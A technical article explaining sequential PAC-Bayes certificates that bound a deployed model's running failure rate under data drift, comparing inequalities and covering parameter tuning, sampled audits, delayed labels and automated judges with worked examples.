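# What sequential PAC-Bayes certificates guarantee when deployment data drift

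## What a running risk certificate states

A sequential PAC-Bayes certificate is an upper bound on how often a deployed machine-learning model fails. The operator publishes it with a stated confidence and recomputes it as new data arrive. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to guarantees that hold with high probability. PAC-Bayes is the branch of learning theory that gives such guarantees for a probability distribution over models, even if the distribution was chosen after seeing the data. Most of the theory was developed for a single sample from an unchanging source. In deployment, however, requests keep coming, the mix of users and topics drifts, and the operator checks the results continually.

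Take an operator who logs the failures of a customer-service model and every Monday publishes the line "failure rate at most 0.33%, confidence 95%". Several different numbers could go by the name "failure rate":

- the share of past requests that failed, which anyone with a complete log can count
- the probability of failure under one fixed distribution of requests, as in a textbook
- the average, over past requests, of the probability that each had of failing when it came in
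- the probability that the next request fails
- the share of failures in some recent window

Authors use similar words for different items on this list. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), for instance, bounds "current deployment risk", which it defines as the mean loss over the last N requests. The uncertainty comes from requests that nobody has labelled yet. A sequential PAC-Bayes certificate bounds the running risk, which is the average of past failure probabilities.

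### From one request to the running risk

A loss scores one request with a number from 0 to 1, usually 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the loss were unbounded, we would need further assumptions to say how far the observed average lies from the true one, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*.

A filtration is the growing record of information available before each request, written F(i-1) before request i. The conditional risk of request i, written mu_i, is the expected loss on that request given F(i-1). If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, mu_i is the probability of failure given that record. Its value depends on what the record includes. Suppose easy and hard requests arrive at random. If the type is known only after the request, mu_i is a weighted average of the two types' failure probabilities.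 If a queue label reveals the type beforehand, mu_i is the failure probability for that type, so it jumps between the two values as the type changes.

The running risk is the plain average of these conditional risks. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, write it as

R_t(theta) = (1/t) Σ E[ f_i(Z_i, theta) | F(i-1) ], summing over i = 1, …, t.

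Here theta is the model, Z_i is everything about request i that affects its score, and f_i is the loss function. f has a subscript because the operator may change the loss function between requests, provided the record before request i determines f_i. The current risk is the next term, mu_(t+1), which the average does not include.

Chugg and colleagues call the whole average the "(conditional) risk". The name "running risk" comes from Podkopaev and Ramdas, who define it with ordinary expectations instead of conditional ones. They assume that requests are independent, so past requests carry no information about the next one and the two definitions agree. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply the term to deployed models and raise an alarm when a lower bound on the running risk exceeds the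 model's nominal risk by more than a set tolerance. A certificate uses an upper bound on the same quantity.

### When it equals the ordinary risk

In the textbook setting, every request is an independent draw from one unknown distribution P. A model's risk is its expected loss under P, and because P is fixed, the model has only one risk. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example of a "numerical certificate" for this setting, which states that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

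The running risk coincides with a fixed risk of this kind only if the conditional risk never changes. One line of algebra shows why:

R_t − R_(t-1) = (mu_t − R_(t-1)) / t.

If the running risk is the same number at every t, the right-hand side is zero at every t, so each mu_t equals that number. Conversely, if every mu_t is the same number, their average, the running risk, equals that number at every t.

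This condition is weaker than requiring no drift, because the requests can change a good deal while the failure probability stays the same. In one illustration by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, and a classifier that separates the two classes well still works. They call such shifts benign and argue that a monitor should ignore them.

In another respect the condition is stronger than it looks, because it is not enough for every request to have the same probability of failing. Suppose that a configuration error occurs at launch with probability one half. Each request fails with probability 0.5% if the error occurs and 0.1% if it doesn't, so before launch every request has a 0.3% chance of failing. As the log grows, it becomes clear whether the error occurred, and the conditional risk approaches 0.5% or 0.1%. The running risk therefore reflects the deployment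 that actually happened, while the 0.3% is an average over both possibilities. Haddouche and Guedj (2022) make the general point in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning* that when data depend on one another, a single expectation must be replaced by a sum of expectations, each conditional on the past.

The running risk can differ greatly from the current risk. Suppose the conditional risk is 0.1% for the first 90,000 requests and 2% for the next 10,000. The expected number of failures is 90 plus 200, so the running risk is 0.29%. The operator's "at most 0.33%" is true of the running risk, even though the current risk is 2%.

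### What links the log to the running risk

The log records only losses, not the conditional risks mu_i, which nobody observes, so the certificate must relate the two. For each request, mu_i minus the observed loss has expectation zero given the earlier record, because mu_i is by definition the expected loss given that record. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, which is a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the usual example. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) describes martingales as a basic tool for sequences that may be dependent.

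The total divided by t is exactly the running risk minus the observed failure rate. This identity holds under any drift, which is why people use the running risk when they want guarantees without assumptions about the data. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same identity for forecasts and calls the average the "predictable" risk. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also covers arbitrary data streams, but its guarantee concerns a weighted average of losses conditioned on the past. The weights affect this average when drift changes the conditional risk, so a reader would then need to know them.

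A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value, given the past, is no larger than its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavorable game. Bounds of this kind convert the martingale into a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, which has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

### Choosing the model after seeing the data

So far theta has been fixed. Suppose instead that the operator tries 100 prompt templates on the same log and certifies the one with the fewest failures. That template's failure count is low partly by luck, and the bound has to account for this.

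PAC-Bayes uses two distributions over models, a prior and a posterior. The prior is fixed before the data are seen. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011) prefer to call it a "reference" distribution in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*. The posterior may depend on the data in any way the operator likes, and despite its name it need not come from Bayes' rule. The certificate covers the average running risk of models the operator draws from the posterior.

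The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the average, under the posterior, of the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior, and a larger divergence loosens the bound. If the prior gives the 100 templates equal probability and the posterior puts all its probability on the winner, the divergence is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. For a single model that the operator froze before deployment, the divergence is zero and the PAC-Bayes bound reduces to an ordinary confidence bound. A prior spread smoothly over the weights of a neural network puts no probability on any single setting of them, so certifying one exact network makes the divergence infinite and the bound vacuous. The posterior therefore has to stay spread out as well.

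### One look or every look

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound holds for one sample size that the analyst picks in advance. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with a bound due to Olivier Catoni for losses between 0 and 1. Fix the prior, the error probability delta, the sample size n and a tuning number lambda. Then, with probability at least 1 − delta, for every posterior at once,

running risk at n ≤ observed loss + lambda/(8n) + (KL + ln(1/delta)) / lambda,

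where the running risk and the observed loss are both averages over the posterior. The time-uniform version starts from the same choices. With probability at least 1 − delta, for every t and every posterior at once,

running risk at t ≤ observed loss up to t + lambda/(8n) + (KL + ln(1/delta)) / (lambda t/n).

The two agree at t = n. What has moved is the phrase "for every t", which now sits inside the probability statement, and n survives only as the date for which the operator tunes the bound. With one frozen model, delta at 5%, n at 10,000 and lambda at 490, the margin above the observed rate is 1.22 percentage points at request 10,000. It is 1.84 points at request 5,000 and 0.92 at request 20,000. With the choice among 100 templates and lambda retuned to 780, the margin at 10,000 rises to 1.95 points. (Even for a frozen model, this inequality would need about 138,000 requests without a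 single failure to reach 0.33%. Sharper ones for rare failures need far fewer.)

An operator who publishes every Monday needs a single probability statement that covers all the weeks together. Each fixed-time bound has a 5% chance of being false, so over 52 issues the union bound on the chance that at least one is false is 260%, which guarantees nothing. Splitting the 5% over the 52 weeks fixes this, but the operator must know the number of issues in advance, and ln(1/delta) rises from 3.0 to 6.9. A fixed-time bound also doesn't cover an operator who waits for a week with good results before publishing, because the sample size then depends on the data. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces the difference between fixed-time and running guarantees to two inequalities. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a supermartingale is large at one fixed time, and Ville's limits the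 chance that it is ever large.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which deals with language models that answer from retrieved documents, also starts from the problem that operators check a system repeatedly and change it, while an ordinary certificate covers one planned check of one configuration. A time-uniform certificate stays valid under repeated checks. It also lets the posterior change from week to week, but each certificate then bounds how the latest posterior would have done on all the past requests. The average performance of the versions that actually served those requests is a separate quantity.

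Time-uniformity also means that the 95% applies to the entire series of certificates, not to the share of Mondays on which the certificate is true. In at least 95% of deployments, every certificate in the series is true. In an unlucky deployment, the certificate could be false for months on end.

When the risk is constant, all the weekly bounds apply to the same number, so the operator can keep the lowest one published so far. This is no longer valid when the conditional risk changes, because the March bound applies to the March average and can't be carried over to June.

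### Where these bounds come from

PAC-Bayes dates from the late 1990s and at first dealt mainly with classifying independent data. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2011) gave an inequality for martingales and applied it to bandit problems, where a learner's own choices determine which outcomes it sees. Seldin and colleagues then supplied a set of such inequalities, one of which assumes that the conditional mean is the same at every step. The others don't need this assumption, so they also hold under drift, but all of them require a sample size fixed in advance.

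*PAC-Bayes Iterated Logarithm Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (Balsubramani, 2015) already had a bound uniform over both posteriors and finite times, so the usual account is slightly unfair in crediting the step to all times to 2022 and 2023. The later work made the technique general. *PAC-Bayes with Unbounded Losses through Supermartingales* (2022) extended it to losses without an upper limit, and Chugg and colleagues showed that many older bounds, including Balsubramani's, follow from one recipe. But a bound that is valid at all times is not necessarily valid under drift. For example, *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) proved a very tight bound for all sample sizes at once, but it assumes independent data with one fixed mean.

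### What the issuer has to settle, in order

1. What counts as a failure, and what goes into the record before each request?
2. Which inequality will the certificate use, and does it hold when the conditional risk changes? The prior, the error budget and the tuning rule belong here, because the issuer has to commit to them before the first outcome.
3. How do failures get into the log? An operator who checks only a sample of requests, or waits weeks for a verdict, does not observe every loss.
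4. Do readers want the past average or the risk of the next request? For the latter, the issuer needs an assumption about how fast the risk can move.
5. Over which stretch of requests does the average run, and what triggers an alarm or a restart?
6. Can users choose their inputs in response to earlier outputs, and do the model's own actions alter later requests?
7. After an update, which version does the number describe?
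8. What wording will keep "failure rate at most 0.33%" from passing for a promise about next week?

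## Choosing a bound that stays valid when the failure rate changes

Chugg and colleagues derive the time-uniform bound quoted earlier, and most related bounds, from one four-step argument. The bounds considered here differ mainly in the first step, so an issuer should check that step to learn whether a bound tolerates drift.

### The proof in four steps

Take losses between 0 and 1, and fix a positive number w, the weight, before the first request. (In the earlier formula, w is lambda/n.)

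Step 1 builds a supermartingale for each model. For a model theta, start with N_0(theta) = 1, and after each request multiply by

exp( w (mu_i − f_i) − w²/8 ),

where f_i is the observed loss and mu_i the conditional risk. By Hoeffding's lemma, if a quantity between 0 and 1 has mean mu_i, the expected value of exp(w(mu_i − f_i)) is at most exp(w²/8). Each factor therefore has expectation at most 1 given the earlier record, whatever mu_i happens to be. Nobody can compute N_t(theta), because nobody observes mu_i, but the proof only needs to know that it is rarely large.

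Step 2 averages N_t(theta) over the prior. The result, N_t, is also a supermartingale, provided the prior doesn't depend on the data. *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses through Supermartingales* (Haddouche and Guedj, 2022) shows where the proof uses this condition. The proof swaps the average over models with the average over future data, which is valid only if the prior's weights are not random. If an operator adjusts the prior after looking at the log, the proof no longer holds.

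Step 3 changes from the prior to the posterior. A formula due to Donsker and Varadhan implies that for any function h of the model, and any posterior,

posterior average of h ≤ KL + ln( prior average of exp(h) ).

The posterior average of h, minus the KL divergence, equals the posterior average of ln(exp(h) · prior/posterior). Because the logarithm is concave, this is at most the logarithm of the posterior average of exp(h) · prior/posterior. The posterior cancels, leaving the logarithm of the prior average of exp(h). Setting h = ln N_t(theta) shows that the posterior average of ln N_t(theta) is at most KL + ln N_t. Seldin and colleagues stress that this relation is deterministic. It holds for every posterior at once, so the operator can search for a good posterior as long as they like.

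Step 4 applies Ville's inequality to N_t. Haddouche and Guedj give a proof of it in two lines: stop the process the first time it exceeds 1/delta, note that the stopped value has expectation at most 1, and apply Markov's inequality to that value. So with probability at least 1 − delta, ln N_t stays at or below ln(1/delta) forever. Together with step 3 this gives, for every t and every posterior,

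w t (running risk − observed loss) − w² t/8 ≤ KL + ln(1/delta).

Dividing by wt gives the bound from the previous section. The proof doesn't require mu_i to stay constant or the requests to be independent. The record may contain information besides the requests and their outcomes, such as queue labels or the time of day.

### Which inequalities need a constant failure rate

The proof used only one fact about mu_i, namely that it is the conditional mean of the loss. Some well-known bounds need more.

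For two probabilities p and q, let kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is the KL divergence between two coins with those biases. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem of Seldin and colleagues states that with probability at least 1 − delta, for a sample size n fixed in advance,

kl(observed failure rate, risk) ≤ (KL + ln((n + 1)/delta)) / n.

This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality for rare failures. Its proof first replaces the losses with independent coin flips that have the same conditional means, which works for any sequence of means. It then counts the outcomes of a coin with the same bias b on every flip. This second step fails under drift because there is no single b to put into the formula.

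Bounds based on betting also assume a common mean, so drift can undermine them. To test a candidate value m for the risk, an operator tracks the fortune of a hypothetical bettor who starts with 1. The bettor picks a stake s_i before each request, and the fortune is then multiplied by 1 + s_i(f_i − m). If the conditional risk is always m, the game is fair, and the fortune has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who sees it reach 20 can therefore rule out m.

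Suppose the conditional risk is zero for the first 5,000 requests and 0.4% for the next 5,000. The bettor stakes −1 on each of the first 5,000 and nothing after that. Against m = 0.2%, the fortune grows to 1.002 to the power 5,000, or about 22,000, and stays there. The operator rules out every value above 0.06%, including 0.2%. But the running risk at request 10,000 is exactly 0.2%, so the certificate is certain to be false.

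Practical betting strategies are less extreme than this one, but they also vary the stakes with the data. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) states that its intervals require every observation to have the same conditional mean, though not the same distribution. In one of its simulations, the first several hundred or thousand observations have a variance of about 0.012 and the rest have a variance of 0.25, all with mean 1/2. After the change, the intervals stayed tight but shrank more slowly. Betting therefore works under drift that doesn't change the failure rate, but an operator who could count on a constant failure rate would have little need for a drift-proof certificate.

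The coin-betting bound of Jang and colleagues and the time-uniform kl bounds of Chugg and colleagues belong in the same group. Chugg and colleagues derive their kl bounds by running the supermartingale argument backwards in time. The general form of that argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every reordering of the requests is equally likely. A stream that moves from easy requests to hard ones is not exchangeable.

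Hoeffding-Azuma and Bernstein bounds don't have this problem. They require only that mu_i − f_i has mean zero given the past, which is true by definition. Bernstein's inequality replaces the allowance w²/8 in step 1 with about 0.718 w² times the conditional variance of the loss, for w up to 1. The operator doesn't observe that variance, but for a loss between 0 and 1 it is at most mu_i. Putting mu_i in its place and solving for the running risk gives

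running risk ≤ ( observed loss + (KL + ln(1/delta))/(wt) ) / (1 − 0.718w).

Another option is to estimate the variance from the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this with conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bounds, which they use instead of betting when a deployed model's risk may vary over time, mainly to raise alarms. If the loss is an amount of money with no upper limit, the theorem of Haddouche and Guedj still applies under drift, but its right-hand side contains a conditional second moment that the operator has to bound using other knowledge.

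*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers an approximate alternative. Its intervals cover the running average of changing conditional means, which is the quantity needed for a certificate, but coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of many observations. I would be wary of a normal approximation here.

 With no failures in the log, the estimated variance is zero, and the approximation would suggest a certainty that the data can't support.

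### Varying weights and the plain average

In step 1, the operator could use a different weight w_i for each request, as long as w_i depends only on the record before request i. The four steps then bound the sum of w_i(mu_i − f_i).

Weights that shrink roughly like 1/√(i ln i) are useful because they bring the margin above the observed loss down to zero as the log grows. With a constant weight w, the margin never falls below w/8. If every mu_i is the same, it factors out of the weighted sum, and dividing by the total weight leaves a bound on the risk.

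When the conditional risk mu_i changes between requests, it can't be factored out of the weighted sum. Chugg and colleagues remark that the weights must then be constant to isolate the plain average. Otherwise the certificate covers a weighted average in which early requests count for more. In the earlier stream, the conditional risk jumps from 0.1% to 2% after 90,000 requests, and the running risk is 0.29%. With weights proportional to 1/√i, the weighted average is only 0.20%, so a published bound of 0.25% would hold for the weighted average but not for the running risk.

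Chugg and colleagues also warn that bounds without assumptions on the data still need the losses to be well behaved given the past, and that for ill-behaved data or losses the bounds may be meaningless. Losses between 0 and 1 meet the formal conditions automatically, but a valid bound can still be uninformative. If the operator replays a test set that a deterministic model has already answered, the record already determines each outcome, so mu_i equals the observed loss and the running risk is the observed failure rate. The certificate then only adds a margin to a rate that the operator could calculate directly from the record.

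### A tighter bound for rare failures

Hoeffding's allowance of w²/8 suits a request that fails half the time, which has a variance of 1/4. A request that fails with probability 0.2% has a variance of about 0.002, which is about 125 times smaller. A different supermartingale in step 1 takes advantage of this smaller variance.

Fix a number eta > 0 in advance and write c = 1 − exp(−eta). The curve exp(−eta x) is convex, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies on or below the straight line 1 − cx. The expected value of exp(−eta f_i), given the earlier record, is therefore at most 1 − c mu_i. So let N_t(theta) start at 1 and multiply it after each request by

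exp(−eta f_i) / (1 − c mu_i).

Each factor has expectation at most 1, and steps 2 to 4 go through as before. With probability at least 1 − delta, for every t and every posterior,

posterior average of Σ −ln(1 − c mu_i) ≤ eta S_t + KL + ln(1/delta),

where S_t is the posterior-averaged count of failures up to request t.

The left-hand side is a sum of logarithms, and the operator wants the running risk. Concavity helps again. The average of ln(1 − c mu_i), over requests and over models, is at most ln(1 − c · running risk). The left-hand side is therefore at least −t ln(1 − c · running risk), and solving for the running risk gives

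running risk ≤ ( 1 − exp( −(eta S_t + KL + ln(1/delta)) / t ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−eta) ).

Drift affects the bound only in the concavity step, where it makes the bound slightly larger than necessary. The step adds nothing if the conditional risk is constant and the posterior puts all its mass on one model. In the stream whose failure rate jumps from 0.1% to 2%, with eta at 0.5, it adds less than 0.001 percentage points to the bound.

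*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) presents a 2007 theorem of Catoni with the same right-hand side as the bound derived above, and counts it among the two tightest known bounds for losses between 0 and 1. The paper states the theorem for a fixed sample size and a single fixed risk. The derivation above gives the same bound for the running risk, at all times and under any drift.

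For losses of 0 or 1 and weight c, the inequality that Chugg and colleagues call "unexpected Bernstein" simplifies to (eta S_t + KL + ln(1/delta))/(ct), which is very slightly larger than the Catoni-type bound. It has an advantage for graded losses because it uses the sum of squared losses. If 200 of 10,000 requests each score 0.1, the total loss is the same as for 20 outright failures, but with eta at 0.5 this inequality gives 0.28% and the Catoni-type bound gives 0.33%.

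### A worked example

An operator has one frozen model, so the KL divergence is zero. The log holds 10,000 requests and 20 failures, an observed rate of 0.2%. With delta = 0.05 and eta = 0.5, ln(1/delta) is 3.0, eta S_t is 10, and 1 − exp(−eta) is 0.393. The exponent is therefore −(10 + 3.0)/10,000, and the bound is (1 − exp(−13.0/10,000))/0.393, or 0.33%, the figure in the operator's Monday notice. If the operator had chosen a posterior with a KL divergence of 5 nats, the bound would be 0.46%.

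The table compares the inequalities on the same log with KL = 0. The Hoeffding and Bernstein weights are the best for this sample size and failure count.

| Inequality | Needs a constant conditional risk | Holds at every t | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-kl | yes | no | 0.51% |
| Coin-betting | yes | yes | 0.45% |
| Hoeffding-Azuma | no | yes | 1.42% |
| Bernstein, with variance replaced by risk | no | yes | 0.38% |
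| Unexpected Bernstein | no | yes | 0.33% |
| Catoni-type | no | yes | 0.33% |

The bounds with the stronger assumption are not the lowest because they adapt to any failure count, which adds logarithmic terms to their formulas. The Catoni-type bound has no such term, but the operator has to choose eta in advance, and 0.5 happens to be close to ideal for 20 failures.

### Choosing eta before the data arrive

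On this log, setting eta to 0.1, 1 or 2 would have given bounds of 0.52%, 0.36% and 0.50% respectively, so a moderately wrong guess is tolerable. A reasonable starting point is eta = sqrt(2(KL + ln(1/delta)) / n), where n is the number of failures the operator expects. For 20 failures, this gives 0.55.

The operator can't try several values afterwards and publish the lowest result as if that value had been chosen in advance. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out a mistake of this kind in two published papers, which optimized a parameter on the data without accounting for the search.

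To search for the best parameter value validly, the operator can follow Seldin and colleagues, who fix a grid of values in advance and divide the allowed error probability among them. With the five values 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3, the operator replaces ln(1/delta) with ln(5/delta), which adds 1.6 nats, and may then publish the lowest of the five bounds. This bound stays valid under drift because all five do. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version that holds for every eta at once and adds up to 5.0 nats for 10,000 requests. However, their proof starts from the kl bound, so their version also requires a common mean.

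Another drawback of a fixed eta is that the bound stays above the observed failure rate even as the log grows. It settles at about eta/(1 − exp(−eta)) times that rate. For eta = 0.5 the factor is 1.27, so if the failure rate holds steady at 0.2%, the certified bound never falls below 0.25%.

Stitching removes this floor. The operator divides time into epochs, each twice as long as the one before, and assigns each epoch its own eta and share of the error budget. The bound in each epoch still counts all requests since the start, with one constant eta, so it bounds the plain running risk. Chugg and colleagues give epoch k the share delta/(1.645 k²), and these shares add up to delta. Request 10,000 falls in the 14th epoch, where splitting delta adds 5.8 nats to the ln(1/delta) term. The added amount then grows slowly, like 2 ln ln t.

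The penalty was larger in earlier work. *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2011) in effect treated every request as its own epoch, which added 2 ln(t + 1), or 18.4 nats at request 10,000. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) combines the two ideas, splitting the budget across epochs and then among the sample sizes within each epoch. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues observe that splitting the budget over time makes any fixed-time PAC-Bayes bound time-uniform. But splitting the budget does not address drift, so a stitched kl bound still needs a constant conditional risk.

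The next table shows the Catoni-type bound, with KL = 0 and delta = 0.05, for a log whose failure rate stays at 0.2%. In the stitched column, the operator has tuned each epoch's eta to that rate.

| Requests (failures) | eta = 0.5 | Grid of five values | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (2) | 1.01% | 1.04% | 1.39% |
| 10,000 (20) | 0.330% | 0.371% | 0.449% |
| 100,000 (200) | 0.262% | 0.246% | 0.267% |
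| 1,000,000 (2,000) | 0.255% | 0.215% | 0.220% |

Stitching is better in theory because its bound converges to the observed rate, but the small grid gives a tighter bound up to a million requests. The grid looks like the sensible choice for most deployments.

### When the log contains no failures

With S_t = 0, the numerator of the Catoni-type bound no longer depends on eta, and a larger eta only brings the denominator closer to 1. In the limit the bound is 1 − exp(−(KL + ln(1/delta))/t), which is at most (KL + ln(1/delta))/t. For a single frozen model this is

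ln(1/delta) / t.

At 95% confidence that is 3.0/t, which statisticians know as the rule of three. Ten thousand requests without a failure give a bound of 0.03%. (How much evidence very rare failures demand is a matter for the section on wording and auditing.)

An operator may commit to the limiting case, where eta is infinite. The supermartingale then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − mu_i) after each clean request, but it drops to zero at the first failure, and the bound is 100% from then on.

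Large finite values of eta have a milder form of the same problem. For a log of 10,000 requests, eta = 3 gives a bound of 0.032% if there are no failures and 0.66% if there are 20. The corresponding bounds are 0.076% and 0.33% with eta = 0.5, and 0.048% and 0.37% with the grid of five values. The grid is again the better choice for an operator who hopes for no failures but can't rule out a few.

### What PAC-Bayes adds

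PAC-Bayes adds nothing when there is only one model and it was frozen before the first request. Steps 2 and 3 are then unnecessary, and the operator can drop the PAC-Bayes terminology.

PAC-Bayes matters once the operator chooses a model after seeing data. Suppose 100 prompt templates each have a true failure rate of 0.2% and fail independently of one another. Over 10,000 requests, each template has about a 0.5% chance of failing nine times or fewer, so there is a 39% chance that at least one of them does. Nine failures with KL = 0 and eta = 0.5 give a bound of 0.19%, which is below the true rate. If the operator picks the best template and certifies it as if it had been the only one, the certificate will therefore be false at least 39% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Including the KL divergence of ln 100 raises the bound for nine failures to 0.31%, which is above the true rate.

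For a finite list with equal prior probabilities, when the operator selects one model, this correction is the same as splitting the error budget 100 ways, so PAC-Bayes adds nothing to that older method. It becomes useful when the operator gives the models unequal prior probabilities or keeps several of them. If the template already in production gets half the prior probability and the other 99 share the rest equally, the correction is 0.7 nats for keeping that template and 5.3 nats for replacing it.

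Keeping several templates can also lower the bound. Suppose the best template failed 20 times and the ten best failed 22 times on average. Certifying the best one alone gives a bound of 0.45%. Spreading the posterior evenly over the ten gives a KL term of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and a bound of 0.41%. That certificate applies to a system that picks one of the ten at random for each request.

Data from before the deployment can also help, because the prior can depend on anything that came before the first certified request, as long as it is fixed by then. An operator with good test results can concentrate the prior on the models that did well. If those models keep doing well, the bound's penalty for moving away from the prior will be small.

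For some simple families of models, a bound can avoid the KL term when the data are independent, but in general not under drift. Take a filter that blocks every answer whose risk score exceeds a threshold, where the operator tunes the threshold on the log. For independent data, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality controls the error at all thresholds at once, although there are infinitely many. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) explains that under drift, an adaptively chosen sequence can keep the observed distribution away from the running average of the conditional ones, at some threshold, for all time. The operator therefore has to list a finite set of thresholds in advance or randomize over a range of them. With a list of 1,000 equally weighted thresholds, the KL term is 6.9 nats, which raises the bound for 20 failures in 10,000 requests from 0.33%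 to 0.51%.

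## Collecting failure data: sampled audits, late labels and automated judges

The bounds so far assume a log of every request's loss, which few operators have. Finding failures requires reading transcripts, some outcomes aren't known for weeks, and operators often use a second model for most of the reading.

### Fixing the definition of failure

The loss function for request i must be predictable, meaning that the record before the request determines it. Suppose each request fails with probability 0.2%, and the operator finds a reason to exclude each failure after seeing it, such as the question being out of scope. The log then records zero loss for every request. In the Catoni-type supermartingale with eta = 0.5, every factor becomes 1/(1 − 0.393 × 0.002), or about 1.0008, but the proof needs factors that average at most 1. The process is therefore certain to pass 20 at about request 3,800,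 and the certificate is false from then on. At request 10,000, it gives an upper bound of 0.076% on the running risk, which is actually 0.2%.

Honest teams also revise their criteria. *PromptOps* (2026), which deals with automated judges, describes evaluation design as defining criteria, inspecting disagreements and extending test sets. A certificate remains valid under such revisions if each new definition applies only from the next request on. It then covers an average of risks under successive definitions, and readers need to know when the definitions changed. To rescore the old log under a new definition, the operator has to list the candidate definitions in advance and accept a looser bound to account for choosing among them, as when choosing among models. With ten equally weighted definitions, the bound for 20 failures in 10,000 requests rises from 0.33% to 0.39%.

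### Random audits

In a random audit, the operator has a person review request i with probability q_i, decided by a random draw. Let A_i be 1 if the audit takes place and 0 otherwise. The inverse-probability estimate of the loss is

z_i = f_i A_i / q_i.

With q_i at 10%, a failure found by audit counts as ten failures, and a request that nobody audits counts as zero.

Given everything known before the draw, including the request and the model's reply, A_i has mean q_i and is independent of f_i, so q_i cancels and the expected value of z_i is the expected loss. Averaging this over everything that the record F(i-1) does not determine gives mu_i. So mu_i − z_i has mean zero given the past, and the martingale argument works under drift as before.

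*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction to compare customer-service configurations. The audit probability can depend on the request and on a judge's score, but the operator must log it and keep it above a positive floor. Without a floor, some requests might never be audited, and the operator could not estimate their failure rate from any amount of data.

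The price is a wider range, because z_i can be as large as 1/q. How much this hurts depends on the inequality. For the Catoni-type bound with a constant q, multiply z_i by q to get A_i f_i, which is 0 or 1 and has conditional mean q mu_i. Then apply the bound and divide by q:

running risk ≤ (1/q) · ( 1 − exp( −(eta S_t + KL + ln(1/delta)) / t ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−eta) ),

where S_t now counts only the failures that the audits found. The table assumes 10,000 requests, 20 failures, one frozen model and delta = 0.05. Audits find failures in proportion to q, and each bound uses a suitable eta or weight.

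| Audit probability | Failures found | Catoni-type | Hoeffding-Azuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.33% | 1.42% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.40% | 2.65% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.77% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 1 | 1.15% | 24.7% |

The margin from Hoeffding's inequality scales with the full range, so it grows tenfold when q falls to 10%. Ao and colleagues also build their intervals from the range, so the width grows like one over the floor. They accept this width to keep the intervals valid under every permitted audit policy. The Catoni-type bound behaves roughly as if the log contained only the audited requests. If 1,000 audits find no failures, the bound can be as low as 0.30%.

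The penalty for choosing among models also grows, because the KL term is divided by q too. Choosing among 100 templates raises the 0.77% to 1.34%. The auditor must also be able to score the templates that did not serve the request. Ao and colleagues explain that a label for the case, such as the customer's true intent, can be used to score every configuration's output, while a verdict on one reply applies only to that reply.

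Auditing more of the requests that a judge flags as suspicious can improve an estimate of the failure rate, but it doesn't always tighten an upper bound. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, shows that sampling such requests more heavily within strata reduces the estimate's mean squared error, and intends the method for tight label budgets and very low error rates. Suppose a judge flags 5% of requests, and these contain 16 of the 20 failures. The operator audits all of these and 5% of the rest, or about 975 requests in total. Even if the audits of the rest find no failures, the Catoni-type bound is 1.06%, worse than the 0.77% from auditing 10% of all requests. The bound has to allow for missed failures among the requests audited at the lower rate, so the lowest audit probability largely determines its value.

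### Labels that depend on the outcome

Many operators learn of failures through complaints. If customers complain about 6 of the 20 failures and the operator counts every other request as a success, the bound with eta = 0.5 is 0.15%, below the true rate of 0.2%. Inverse-probability weights can't correct this, because a failure that nobody complains about has no chance of entering the log. The operator can keep investigating every complaint, with q_i = 1, but also needs to audit a random sample of the requests that drew no complaint.

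Averaging over the reviewed cases alone gives a different error. Suppose 10% of requests look uncertain to a judge and fail with probability 1.1%, while the rest fail with probability 0.1%, so the overall failure rate is 0.2%. If people review all the uncertain requests and a random tenth of the rest, the failure rate among reviewed cases tends to 0.63%, however long the reviewing continues. Ao and colleagues prove that this plain average converges to the expected value of q times the outcome, divided by the expected value of q. The selection in this example makes the model look worse than it is, but a policy that favours easy cases would make it look better.

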